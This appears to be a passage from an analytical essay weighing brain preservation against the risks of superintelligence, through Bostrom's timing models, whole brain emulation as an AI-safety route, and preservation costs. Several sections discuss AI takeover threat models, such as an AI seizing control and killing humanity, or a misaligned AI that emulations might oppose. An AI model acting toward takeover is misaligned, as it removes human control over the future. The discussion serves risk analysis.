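The most detailed analysis of this trade-off is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for emulation. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. He takes a person-affecting view, considering only people alive today, and leaves future generations for later work.

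His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If it goes well, medicine holds everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Let *x* be the chance that it goes badly. Launching raises life expectancy if

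(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The threshold is so high because superintelligence is assumed to add so many years of life. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Bostrom notes that *x* could stand for the expected share of people who die. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that the same calculation would then justify killing 97% of humanity to give the other 3% very long lives, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. Bostrom's later models include some factors this one omits, such as the possibility that a person's thousandth year matters less to them than their fortieth.

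Since nobody has to choose between now and never, Bostrom also asks how long to wait. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and safety research reduces it at a steady rate *r*. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a success (1/1,400). The delay that gives people alive today the longest expected lives is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

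If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years. Immediate launch is best when the expression in square brackets is below 1. Long waits make sense only if the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace, because fast progress soon makes waiting unnecessary and very slow progress makes it nearly useless.

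Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a finished system to test. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach the capability quickly and then perhaps pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He does not present this as a policy recommendation, and he lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing the work into secret military projects or turning into a permanent ban.

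Some readers still took the paper as support for haste. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as mostly favouring acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, and that it might be one part of a more plausible set of values.

The acceptable delay depends heavily on how much weight future generations are given. One commenter reran the timing model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example with a 20% starting risk, this assumption lengthens the acceptable delay from eight months to almost 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

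Someone who counts future generations equally with the living hardly needs preservation as a reason to wait, unless they think delay brings serious dangers. The argument from preservation is mainly for people who care most about those already alive. Even then, the acceptable risk depends on whose interests count. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people should accept more.

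### Adding preservation to the model

Bostrom's paper considers what would happen if fewer people died during the wait, though it does not mention preservation. He suggests that if medicine were about to slow age-related decline by 90%, people might sensibly wait 50 years for safer AI, with fewer deaths than in 10 years of waiting today.

Preservation would similarly reduce the harm of waiting. The following extension of Bostrom's reasoning is only illustrative. Let *m* be the share of people who die each year, *c* the share of the dying who enter preservation, and *q* each preserved person's chance of revival if superintelligence goes well. Let *s* be the chance that it goes well if launched now, and *s*′ the chance if launched a year later.

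With an immediate launch, the expected share of today's population that reaches the long lives Bostrom describes is *s*. After a year's delay, it is *s*′ × (1 − *m*(1 − *cq*)), because a fraction *m* has died and a fraction *cq* of those people can come back. The delay pays if

*s*′/*s* > 1/(1 − *m*(1 − *cq*))

About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. The table shows how many percentage points a year's delay would have to cut from a 20% risk of catastrophe to be worthwhile. The last column uses Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, which is too high for next year but becomes more realistic as today's population ages.

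| Share of the dying preserved | Chance of revival | Fall needed if 0.75% die each year | Fall needed if 2.5% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.60 | 2.05 |
| 1% | 25% | 0.60 | 2.05 |
| 10% | 25% | 0.59 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.53 | 1.79 |
| Everyone | 25% | 0.45 | 1.53 |
| Everyone | 75% | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The calculation leaves out the value of the extra year of ordinary life and assumes that a catastrophe would destroy preserved people along with everyone else. The 25% figure is close to the American doctors' median estimate, which assumed good preservation and excluded storage failure, so a realistic figure for ordinary deaths could be lower. It could also be higher, because *q* assumes a superintelligence that can cure ageing, and such a system should be good at revival if the brain's information survives.

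How much preservation directly reduces the harm of delay depends on the share of dying people who are preserved. Even preserving 1% would mean about 620,000 preservations a year, and the fall in risk needed to justify a delay would still be almost the same as with no preservation. Nectome, by comparison, seems not to have preserved its first client yet.

Bostrom's timing model gives a similar result. In the example where the best delay was eight months, preserving everyone who dies would lengthen it to a little over three years, assuming a 25% chance of revival. Preserving 1% of them would add about a week. Including a modest concern for future generations, as the commenter's version does, lengthens the delay much more than universal preservation does.

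Several LessWrong commenters complained that the paper left out preservation. One said that if superintelligence could probably recover preserved minds, it was absurd to recommend launching immediately when the risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year. In the timing model, this complaint holds only if everyone who dies is preserved and revival works at least about half the time.

Someone who appears to be Bostrom agreed in a reply that progress in cryonics would lengthen the best delay, but said that current technology may already preserve people well enough and hardly anyone signs up, partly because preservation cuts people off from their society. Bostrom's paper also provides a rough upper limit on how much wider use could lengthen the delay. When he assumes that the death rate drops almost to nothing as soon as a superintelligence is ready, the best pauses grow only modestly, because most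 of the safety gains come early and he discounts future years at 3%. They grow much more in some high-risk cases if he halves the discount rate. Preservation would lengthen the pauses less than such a drop in deaths, since preserved people still lose the years they spend in storage and may never be revived.

Even universal preservation would change the decision only for people who are already close to undecided about delay. Grace (2025) argues in *Winning the power to lose* that people who want to speed up AI and people who want to slow it down both benefit from surviving. In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a well-timed two-year pause would cut the risk of an AI takeover by about half, or perhaps a third. If he is right, delay is clearly worthwhile even without preservation.

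Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, puts the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4%, and doubts that a one-year pause would reduce it much. At that level of risk, a one-year pause would have to lower the risk by 0.73 percentage points to be worthwhile without preservation, or by 0.54 if everyone who died had a 25% chance of revival. Even the lower figure is more than an eighth of the 4%, so Barnett would still have reason to oppose the pause. Greenblatt likewise thinks cryonics makes little difference to the decision, although he suggests a very cheap version might save lives more efficiently than speeding up AI.

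### What supporters claim

In August 2026 Zeleznikow-Johnston argued for preservation in response to Bostrom. "Make death less certain, though, and large risks stop looking so reasonable," he wrote. He also finds it odd to expect that superintelligence would give people almost unlimited control over biology but could do nothing for a well-preserved brain.

In Bostrom's simplest model, someone certain to receive good preservation has reason to accept less risk from superintelligence. Suppose they have a 25% chance of revival for another 1,400 years even if nobody launches a superintelligence now. Refusing the gamble then gives them 40 + 0.25 × 1,400 = 390 expected years instead of 40, and the highest risk worth accepting falls from 97% to about 72%. A 72% threshold would still justify gambles that most people would find appalling.

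Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the claim that people would die because of a delay. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, from an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built in a hurry would kill "exactly the same people" it was supposed to save. They recommend ordinary medical research, AI limited to narrow medical tasks, and brain preservation. They also recommend signing up for preservation to people who privately accept the danger to everyone for a chance at their own immortality, because preservation "gives you better odds than a rogue superintelligence would".

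That comparison assumes that the superintelligence would be rogue, which is the point in dispute. If a woman will die before a delayed launch, an immediate launch would save her with probability 1 − *x*, and preservation with probability *q* at best. If *q* is 25%, an immediate launch is better for her unless the risk *x* exceeds 75%, even if a later launch would be perfectly safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is that high, but many of the people they hope to persuade do not.

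Preservation therefore gives the old and ill only a weak self-interested reason to accept a delay, since, as Bostrom observes, they have the most to gain from an early launch. They may still prefer to wait for the sake of their children. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in danger for a possible cure.

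For pessimists, the case for delay hardly depends on preservation. If the risk is 95%, a year's delay has to reduce it by only about 0.04 percentage points to be worthwhile, because people would be unlikely to survive an immediate launch anyway. Preservation is useful to pessimists mainly as something to offer people who don't want to wait.

### Harms's four futures

Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In an essay that Nectome paid him to write, he asks whether preservation still makes sense when AI might transform the world within decades, and considers four possible futures:

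| Future | What preservation would offer |
|---|---|
| AI goes well | A chance for people who die shortly before the cures arrive |
| AI kills everyone | Almost nothing, because preserved people would die too |
| AI progress slows down | Much the same as in a world without advanced AI |
| A messy mixture | A chance to outlast disruption, since fixed brains can survive power failures |

In the first future, preservation would mostly benefit people who can't wait, such as Harms's 90-year-old grandmother. If the optimists' predictions are a few years too early, more people will die in the meantime whom preservation could save. This is the best case for preservation as insurance, because the wait would be short and revival technology would arrive soon afterwards.

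The second future is more awkward. Harms accepts that someone who could noticeably reduce the risk of extinction for the price of a preservation should do that instead. He thinks few people have that opportunity, and compares preservation with buying a bigger house, travelling or fighting cancer. He also mentions a remote hope that an uncaring AI might keep preserved people to study them or sell them to kinder aliens, but he puts little weight on it. It is also a poor reason to sign up, because an owner might revive them for its own purposes.

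The fourth future includes failed AI takeovers, sudden government bans, and AIs that win legal rights. Harms argues that preservation remains useful in nearly all of these cases. He may be right, though a war or a collapse of government could destroy the organisation that looks after the brains.

These scenarios mostly explain why an individual might buy preservation. Harms's separate argument about delay is that hoping for a very long life can make people more patient, and that communities of technologists in which preservation is normal would feel less need to build AI as fast as possible. "Utopia does not demand recklessness," he writes. He says his own plans brought him peace of mind, but he was already among those most worried about AI, so his experience is weak evidence of how someone in a hurry to build it would respond.

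### Whether fear of death drives the race

Preservation can reduce the pressure to build superintelligence quickly only to the extent that fear of death causes that pressure. Zeleznikow-Johnston doubts that this fear is the main motive at the leading AI companies. Their heads are middle-aged and have decades of normal life ahead, so they have little personal need for superintelligence to arrive a year sooner. He considers money and power more plausible motives.

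A commenter on Grace's essay argues that wanting superintelligence before one dies of old age made more sense when it seemed many decades away. If it could arrive within a few years, a short delay would only slightly reduce most healthy adults' chance of living to see it.

In *Removing the pressure to rush* (2026), David Wood gives fear of death a larger role. He has a stake, because he is the part-time executive director of a foundation that raises money for research on ageing. He often hears people argue that superintelligence might kill them but ageing certainly will, and he thinks despair about conventional medicine makes them more willing to take risks with AI. He calls this a hypothesis and accepts that profit, prestige and rivalry between countries also drive the AI race.

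Zeleznikow-Johnston replies that a justification can matter in public even if it isn't the real motive. A company that wants to resist regulation will find "people are dying" easier to say than "we want to control the most powerful technology ever built". The investor Marc Andreessen made such an argument in a manifesto, where he called deaths "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but someone stopped that AI from existing. A credible alternative for dying people would make it harder to use their deaths as an argument against caution.

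This is a better argument than the claim that preservation would calm the executives, but it depends on the public finding preservation credible. Almost half of the American doctors surveyed thought revival implausible. A politician who answered an appeal on behalf of cancer patients by offering to store their brains would probably lose the debate, at least until researchers had much better evidence that preservation works. Preservation would also do nothing to reduce rivalry between companies or countries, which may each fear that a competitor will build superintelligence first.

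Promoting preservation could even backfire by making some people more impatient for superintelligence. Campaigners argue that death is a preventable disaster, and someone who accepts this but doubts the procedure may want superintelligence sooner. A family with a relative already in storage may too, because every year of waiting adds to the chance that the custodian will fail.

### Why a cure for ageing is more attractive

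In a comment on Grace's essay, Jono argues that people who would die before superintelligence arrives already have an option in cryonics. If they think its chances of working are too low, they could try to improve it before trying something that might kill everyone. Jono takes the lack of investment in cryonics among people who want faster AI as a sign that they haven't thought carefully about where they are heading.

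Barnett, who describes himself as on the accelerationist side, replies that he cares about nearly everyone on Earth and can't persuade them all to sign up for cryonics. He adds that a cure for ageing would be far better, because it would spare people the illness and decline that come before death. He would rather support both cryonics and faster AI.

He is right about coverage in his first answer, and the calculation above shows how much it matters. In his second, he identifies a cost that counting deaths leaves out. Universal preservation would not relieve a man's arthritis or failing eyesight during a ten-year delay, and a person whose dementia destroys memories before death might have little left to preserve. Neither point shows that the benefits of haste are worth the danger, but a fair comparison has to include the suffering that delay would prolong.

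Medicine that slows ageing, developed without superintelligence, would meet both objections better than preservation. Wood hopes to demonstrate its potential by at least doubling the remaining lifespan of mice aged 18 months, which normally live to about 30 months. His foundation's first project combined four treatments, whose effects added up but fell short of that goal. A second project will combine eight. Wood thinks success would show people that existing kinds of research can solve ageing, and so remove one reason to rush towards superintelligence.

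Success is more likely in a later project, which Wood expects to finish by the end of 2030, and treatments for people would take longer. If superintelligence is only a few years away, the results may come too late to affect the race. But someone dying this year could use preservation, if a provider can reach them in time. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom also prefers longevity medicine, because people would accept it more readily, but notes that progress has been slow and that expensive treatments might not reach most of the world.

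### Evidence that preservation changes minds

There seems to be no good evidence that making preservation plans changes anyone's view of AI. In the surveys, neuroscientists and doctors gave their views on whether preservation might work, but the published results do not cover whether it would make people more willing to wait for safer AI. Individual examples are mixed. Harms worries about AI and has bought preservations, whereas Barnett supports cryonics and wants AI to advance faster.

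Researchers could study the question by giving one randomly chosen group a realistic account of preservation and another group an account of an unrelated medical technology, then asking both how much risk from AI they would accept to get cures a year earlier. They could learn more this way than by comparing the opinions of people who have and haven't signed up for preservation, which would not settle the question. Many early supporters of preservation belong to the same circles as people who worry about AI, so an interest in the long-term future could explain both the support and the worry.

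Answers from AI developers, investors and officials would be especially informative, because they have more influence over the pace of AI development than the general public. But even a clear effect on their answers might not last, or might not change what they do when a competitor is about to overtake them. A follow-up could check whether those who became more cautious went on to support slower development, and whether anyone in the first group had signed up for preservation.

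## Whether emulated humans would reduce the risk from AI

The second argument linking preservation to existential risk is that emulated humans would be safer than other powerful digital minds, or could help make those minds safe. This argument works only if emulations exist while people are still deciding how to build very capable AI. The argument about delay holds even if nobody revives a preserved person until after superintelligence arrives.

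### The appeal of a familiar mind

An accurate emulation would begin with the values of the person it copied, whereas a new kind of AI might have almost any goals. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as summarised in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), also prefers emulations because they and ordinary people should find it fairly easy to understand each other. Emulations would be an improvement if they were safer than a new kind of AI, even if they weren't perfectly safe.

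A 2011 version of the argument compares two scenarios. In the first, scientists build an AI that they believe is friendly and connect it to the internet. In the second, they upload a thousand engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and business people. If the AI has the wrong goals, there may be nothing equally capable to stop it, whereas if a few of the uploads turn out to be ruthless, the others can oppose them, provided nobody has gained a decisive head start.

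Emulations might also provide more time to work on AI safety. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, imagines a project four years ahead of its rivals, as she says the United States was with the nuclear bomb. If its emulations ran a thousand times faster than living brains, they would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) discusses a similar plan to produce emulations before 2040 and use them to run safety researchers faster.

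Speeds like Salamon's now look out of reach. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, puts the limit at about five times the speed of a living brain. A detailed model has to update its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the processors must finish one step before any can begin the next. Calculation alone takes about 11 microseconds per step, which fits in the 20 microseconds available at five times normal speed but not in the 10 available at ten times. At the fivefold limit, Salamon's four-year lead would provide 20 years of thinking time instead of 4,000. Better chips could raise the limit, but at a hundred times normal speed, sending a single message across the network would take the whole step.

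Emulated researchers would also be expensive. djbinder's central estimate is that running one would cost $40,000 an hour. Even at top speed, each hour of thinking would cost $8,000, 40 times the cost of a senior professional. All the AI computing power expected in the world by the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 emulations. djbinder calls these figures rough, and the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices behind them, but the figures would have to be wrong by a large factor for emulations to be a cheap source of research.

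### What partial success would give AI developers

Research on emulation might speed up development of the AI that its supporters worry about. Salamon explained in a talk that emulation needs computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and that progress in any of them also helps developers build brain-like AI. Such an AI might learn as well as a person without having a person's upbringing or feelings. Carl Shulman, who worked on the question with Salamon, agreed in 2011 that it would probably be safer for emulations to come first, but he did not think this made speeding up emulation the best use of effort.

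*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) argues that this by-product would probably arrive first. Researchers will have models of some pieces, such as the rules by which neurons learn, long before they can reproduce a whole person. An AI developer can use machine learning to fill the gaps with anything that works, but an emulation project has to fill them with something human, or it loses its reason for trusting the result. Such a large project would be hard to keep secret, and some people already want the knowledge. The post mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where a neuroscientist hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

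One reply is that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Koene and Sandberg concluded that emulation might not help AI research much, because it need not depend on a better understanding of the brain's algorithms. That may be true of a copy that runs for a few minutes and never learns, but an emulated researcher must form new memories. Engineers would therefore have to know how experience changes synapses, which developers of brain-like AI would also want to know.

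In the comments on the 2026 post, its author guesses how long each emulation would have to stay accurate for a large team of them to solve the problem of dangerous AI. The author doubts that two minutes or even thirty would be enough, finds five to ten hours just about plausible, and thinks a month would probably do. If these guesses are right, the emulations that are safest to develop would probably be of little use.

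Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, largely shares these worries about emulation projects but defends the mapping of brain wiring. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, he separates the cortex, which he thinks runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain the innate drives behind human motives. A map of the cortex would mostly show what a brain has learned and reveal little about how it learns. The deeper regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and Byrnes estimates that researchers carefully characterise only about ten of these a year. A map could show which groups to study first, and the results might help designers give an AI something like compassion. *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, published by the American policy institute IFP, makes a similar case for mapping the circuits behind reward, self-control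 and sociality.

This plan avoids much of the danger of helping AI developers, but it may be too slow. Byrnes speaks of a basic map of the human brain arriving in 2040, 2050 or later. The plan would also help most if future AI learned in a brain-like way from built-in drives, and it isn't clear how designers would add such drives to a language model.

The spillover objection is weaker than it was in 2011, because AI has advanced a long way without a detailed understanding of the brain. djbinder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring human-level AI (AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people) forward by only about a day. The objection would become stronger again if ordinary AI stalled or governments paused it, since a leaked learning algorithm could then offer a way around the stall or pause. Emulation would also be most useful in those conditions.

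### Two transitions instead of one

Emulations would not necessarily remove the need for other AI. Salamon points out that if human researchers can design a more capable AI, faster emulated researchers can design it sooner. Drawing on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hilton (2022) raises the resulting objection in the 80,000 Hours profile *Whole brain emulation* that society would have to survive the arrival of emulations and then of more capable AI.

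Let *c* be the chance that emulations cause a catastrophe, *a* the chance that AI causes one if it comes first, and *a*′ the chance that it causes one if emulations have already arrived safely. Having emulations first reduces the total risk only if

*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*′ < *a*

If *a* is 20% and *c* is 5%, emulations must bring the later risk from AI below about 16%, or below about 11% if *c* is 10%. Emulations therefore have to be safer than AI and also make the later transition considerably safer, either through their research or by helping rival developers to cooperate.

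Hilton notes that emulation should at least give some warning, because researchers will almost certainly emulate a worm before a human. A commenter on the 2026 post suggests emulating flies, then mice, then small primates, and testing each emulation against the real animal. The early stages would pose little direct risk, since an emulated mouse is very unlikely to take over the world. However, a successful primate emulation might reveal learning rules that AI developers could use before the project reached humans.

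### Whether the copies would stay humane

Trusting emulations because they are human assumes the copying is accurate. djbinder points out that drugs, hormones and lack of sleep affect how people learn and feel. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for changing its synapses might therefore resemble the original person after years of drug use. A project that uploaded a trusted scientist could end up with someone "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy in the strange circumstances of living as an emulation, and some people are cruel or selfish to begin with.

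Owners might also change emulations on purpose. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how an owner could give thousands of copies different training or simulated brain surgery, keep the most productive one and delete the rest. Copies that accepted deletion would have an advantage over copies that resisted it. Shulman expects competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Owners who refused alterations that increased output could go out of business, even if those alterations risked causing insanity or changing an emulation's values.

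Similar methods could make emulations more reliable. Operators could test a saved copy thoroughly, run it briefly, and reset it before its values drifted. Shulman suggests that two hostile countries could use joint teams of such copies to inspect each other for treaty violations, then reset them so that they could not reveal any other secrets they had learned. He recognises that a dictator could staff a police force in the same way. Even a good government using this method would create and delete huge numbers of people. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that it would be extremely hard to avoid both dangerous AI and the mistreatment of AI that deserves moral concern.

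The economist Robin Hanson, who set out an early version of this future in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), expects large economic disruption. In an interview with World Transformed, he advises people to prepare for a sudden fall in wages and lists war, slavery and extinction among the risks of not preparing. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg think much depends on computer security. If computing power is easy to steal, the arrival of emulations is more likely to destabilise relations between countries. They tentatively conclude that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual.

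According to djbinder's figures, the world's computers still could not run billions of emulations if they appeared suddenly. That makes the economic danger less immediate, but it also means there could be few emulated safety researchers. A long pause on AI would change both if chip factories kept running, because there would be many more computers by the time the first emulations arrived.

### Which kinds of pause would leave enough time

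Hanson's 1994 scenario assumes that computers become powerful enough to run a human-level mind before anyone knows how to write one, so people copy existing human minds instead. But by late 2026, AI systems were doing much of their developers' research, while nobody had emulated a mouse or even finished mapping its brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. A workshop cited in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* rated emulation as potentially the most valuable contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, but also the least feasible.

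*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that emulation has different bottlenecks from machine learning, so it might continue if AI stalled. But AI shows no sign of stalling for the decades that emulation would need. It is now very unlikely that people will emulate humans before they build human-level AI, which was the original hope.

Emulation built with AI's help is more plausible. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the further progress in mapping brains and simulating their circuits. djbinder estimates how long the remaining work would take if developers already had human-level AI:

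| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Work out how neurons change with experience | 3–12 months |
| Emulate a mouse and check its behaviour | 2–4 months |
| Prepare, scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2–4 months |

The steps mostly have to happen in sequence, so together they would take 7 to 20 months if nothing went badly wrong. Advanced AI could design experiments and correct brain maps almost instantly, but laboratory-grown neurons would still need one to three months to mature before each round of tests. Without a pause, developers could build far more capable AI in that time, and the emulations might arrive after the most important decisions.

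A pause would have to last until the emulations were ready. If it has the same chance of collapsing each month, its chance of lasting for a time *T* is exp(−*T*/*L*), where *L* is its average length. The table compares two illustrative cases:

| Average length of the pause | Emulation takes 1 year, with advanced AI | Emulation takes 20 years, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37% | Almost zero |
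| 5 years | 82% | 2% |
| 20 years | 95% | 37% |

Schons estimates that a generic emulation is about twenty years away, and most neuroscientists expect a much longer wait. A pause that began today would therefore probably have to last for decades. A short pause could be enough if it began when AI could already do most of the scientific work, and if governments banned anything more capable but still allowed people to use that AI. Those conditions would be hard to meet, but this version of the argument has the best chance.

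Starting research now would help only slightly. If it made emulation ready a short time Δ sooner, the chance of finishing before the pause collapsed would rise by about (Δ/*L*) exp(−*T*/*L*). The increase is largest when *L* equals *T*. djbinder estimates that $100 million spent before human-level AI would save about 0.3 months, because advanced AI would soon redo most of the work. If the remaining work takes 12 months, that saving would raise the chance by at most 0.9 percentage points.

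### What preserved brains would add

Preserved brains would only provide people to scan, and a project that can copy emulations needs very few. They would not make microscopes faster or reveal how neurons learn. Ordinary brain donors would be enough for Byrnes's map of human drives.

Living volunteers would usually be better subjects for emulation than brains preserved years earlier. The project could choose people with the right skills, test them for months, and compare their emulations with the results. Scanning would kill them, so the volunteers might be terminally ill, or the project could use donors who had just died. Either way, technicians could prepare the brain with the chemicals the latest scanner required, whereas someone preserving a brain in 2027 would have to guess which molecules a later project would need.

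Preservation would matter if the aim were to emulate a particular person who had already died, such as a safety researcher with rare abilities. But that person's knowledge of AI would be out of date, and there might be no recent tests to compare the emulation with. Early scans are also likely to fail, so it would be better to practise on brains donated to science than to risk the only copy of someone who hoped to live again.

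### Preserved people as a reserve

Preserved people might instead serve as a reserve of human minds after a catastrophe. For that to work, their brains would have to survive it, and so would someone able and willing to revive them.

| After the catastrophe | Prospects for preserved people |
|---|---|
| Nobody survives and no capable machines remain | Nobody can revive them |
| A few people survive without advanced technology | Revival has to wait until their descendants surpass today's science |
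| Many people survive with their technology | Revival may be possible, but humanity can recover without it |
| An AI takes control and kills everyone else | Revival depends on what the AI wants |

In the second case, preserved experts would be revived too late to help. Survivors would badly need engineers and doctors, but a society able to revive the dead would already have rebuilt its industry and medicine. Books and tools would be more useful in the meantime. The preserved people could still benefit if their brains lasted, which would be more likely in permafrost than in a freezer.

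If a disease killed everyone, preserved minds could restart humanity, but only if capable machines remained with instructions to revive those minds. People would have to build the machines before the catastrophe and make them trustworthy enough to work without supervision. That would require first solving much of the problem of making AI safe.

In the last case, preserved people would depend on Harms's remote hope that an uncaring AI might keep them for study or trade. An AI civilisation with the resources of many stars could store them using almost none of those resources, which he compares to keeping a great-grandmother's notes instead of burning them for fuel. Even machines that cared only about producing bitcoin might spare them, because they could trade them for matter and energy with aliens too powerful to conquer.

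An AI that wanted to study humans could also scan some of the billions still alive, whose brains would be in better condition. Preserved people would have the advantage of needing few resources and being unable to resist. Trade would require aliens who are within reach, want humans and treat them well, and there is no evidence for any of this. Even if preservation did save people this way, it would save only those in storage. Humanity would still have lost control of its future, which is an existential catastrophe even if some people survive.

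## Costs and comparison with other causes

Premise 6 is that preserving brains does more good than other uses of the same money and work. Testing it means estimating what it costs to give one person a chance of revival, then asking what else the money could do.

### What providers charge

Buyers pay for a procedure and for storage that may have to last a century or more. Many also need standby, a team that waits near a dying person to start the procedure quickly. *The Total Cost of Biostasis*, a comparison of providers from September 2025, warns that some of the lowest advertised prices exclude standby. The table combines figures from that comparison with those Harms gathered in April 2026.

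| Provider | Price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nectome | $250,000 | Fixation and cold storage of the whole body after a planned death |
| Alcor | $220,000 whole body, $80,000 head only | Standby, vitrification and storage |
| Tomorrow Biostasis, Berlin | €200,000 whole body, €75,000 brain only | Standby, vitrification and storage |
| Cryonics Institute | $28,000 or $35,000, depending on membership | Vitrification and storage, without standby |
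| Cryonics Institute with a hired standby team | About $113,000 | Standby, vitrification and storage |
| Sparks Brain Preservation, Oregon | $36,000 to $59,000 | Fixation and storage of the brain |

All these prices come from the sellers. Some providers also charge membership fees, such as the €50 a month that Fortune (2024) reports for Tomorrow Biostasis.

Sparks used to be far cheaper. In September 2025 its founder, Jordan Sparks, was paying for the procedure and storage himself, and a member who lived near the company's base in Salem paid $2,800. A staff member had guessed that preserving someone who died locally would cost about $2,600 to $4,800 without this subsidy, including funeral fees. Fixing a brain and keeping it in fluid can therefore be cheap, but the old price depended on a subsidy that no longer seems to apply.

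Storage costs depend mainly on temperature. Harms cites figures of $2,200 a year for a place in liquid nitrogen at Alcor and $140 a year for the same space in a warehouse at −20°C. Nectome's rule is to set aside an endowment of a hundred times the yearly cost, which would be $220,000 for liquid nitrogen and $14,000 for the warehouse. Harms guesses that Nectome will set aside about $30,000 per client to be safe, and that the procedure will cost it about $50,000. That would leave $170,000 of the list price. Nectome says the price also has to cover advertising, legal costs and some slack, and will probably fall if the company grows.

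Until the end of April 2026, Nectome also sold preservations in advance for $100,000 and discount cards for $20,000. A card took 10% off the full price immediately and another 9% for each year that passed, so it would cover the full price after ten years. A holder who died after five years would still owe $112,500. Nectome's staff described the offer as a reward for early supporters who accepted some risk, and did not expect to repeat it for long.

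Harms pays about $250 a year for a life insurance policy that will pay out $250,000 if he dies before 2042. Such policies are cheap because most holders outlive them, and if Harms outlives his, he will need another way to pay for preservation. Insurance spreads the cost of preservation among many people but doesn't reduce it.

### Nectome's prospects as a business

The discount card is worth its price only if Nectome stays in business. Harms estimates that the company was spending $1 million to $1.2 million a year and started 2026 with about $750,000, enough for seven to nine months. Its chief executive told him that a group of investors had recently withdrawn without explanation. Harms suspects that Nectome began selling preservations when it did because it needed the money.

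The cards helped with this but created a later debt. If the $20,000 from each card doubles in ten years and a preservation costs the company $80,000, the company ends up about $40,000 short per card. Thirty cards would bring in $600,000 at once and lead to a shortfall of $1.2 million.

Harms puts Nectome's fixed costs at about $1.85 million a year once it is operating. At the full price, the margin on 11 clients a year would cover that. He estimates that 500,000 people who could afford the price die each year in a way compatible with assisted dying in Oregon, so the company would need about one in 45,000 of them. Song also told him that preserving two dogs a month would keep the company going. At about $50,000 each, the dogs would bring in $1.2 million a year, which would roughly cover its current spending but leave nothing for the cost of preserving them.

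The main doubt is about demand. Harms thinks fewer than 50 people a year enter cryopreservation worldwide, although several providers charge less than Nectome and don't require a planned death. Song has predicted thousands of preservations a year within a few years. Harms gives that a 6% chance, and a 25% chance of reaching that level by 2040. A commenter on *Less Dead* who turned down a chance to invest also found Song's revenue forecasts wildly optimistic, though he was later inclined to buy a preservation.

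Leaving aside what AI might do to the world, Harms gives Nectome a 40% chance of collapsing over the next half-century, a 35% chance of modest success and a 25% chance of transforming the field. These are guesses by a customer who wants the company to succeed, but they still imply that buying a preservation decades early carries a large commercial risk as well as a scientific one.

### Cost per expected revival

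To compare preservation with other ways of saving lives, divide its cost by the chance that it leads to revival:

cost per expected revival = cost of one preservation ÷ chance of revival

| Cost | Chance of revival | Cost per expected revival |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000, Nectome's card after ten years | 25% | $80,000 |
| $250,000, Nectome's list price | 25% | $1 million |
| $30,000, roughly the Cryonics Institute without standby | 5% | $600,000 |

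The lower chance in the last row illustrates the possible effect of long delays before preservation. A cheaper procedure can therefore cost more per revival than a more expensive one.

The $80,000 figure is too low. If Nectome had a 30% chance of failing before the card could be used, the cost per expected revival would be about $114,000. The $20,000 figure also isn't the cost of preserving someone who is dying now, because a new card takes only a tenth off the price they would pay.

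The 25% is also optimistic. It matches the American doctors' median, which left out storage failure and whether anyone would develop and use the technology. If the brain has a 61% chance of surviving a century in storage, and civilisation then has a 70% chance of being able to revive people and a 70% chance of choosing to, the overall chance falls to about 7.5% and the cost at Nectome's list price rises to $3.3 million.

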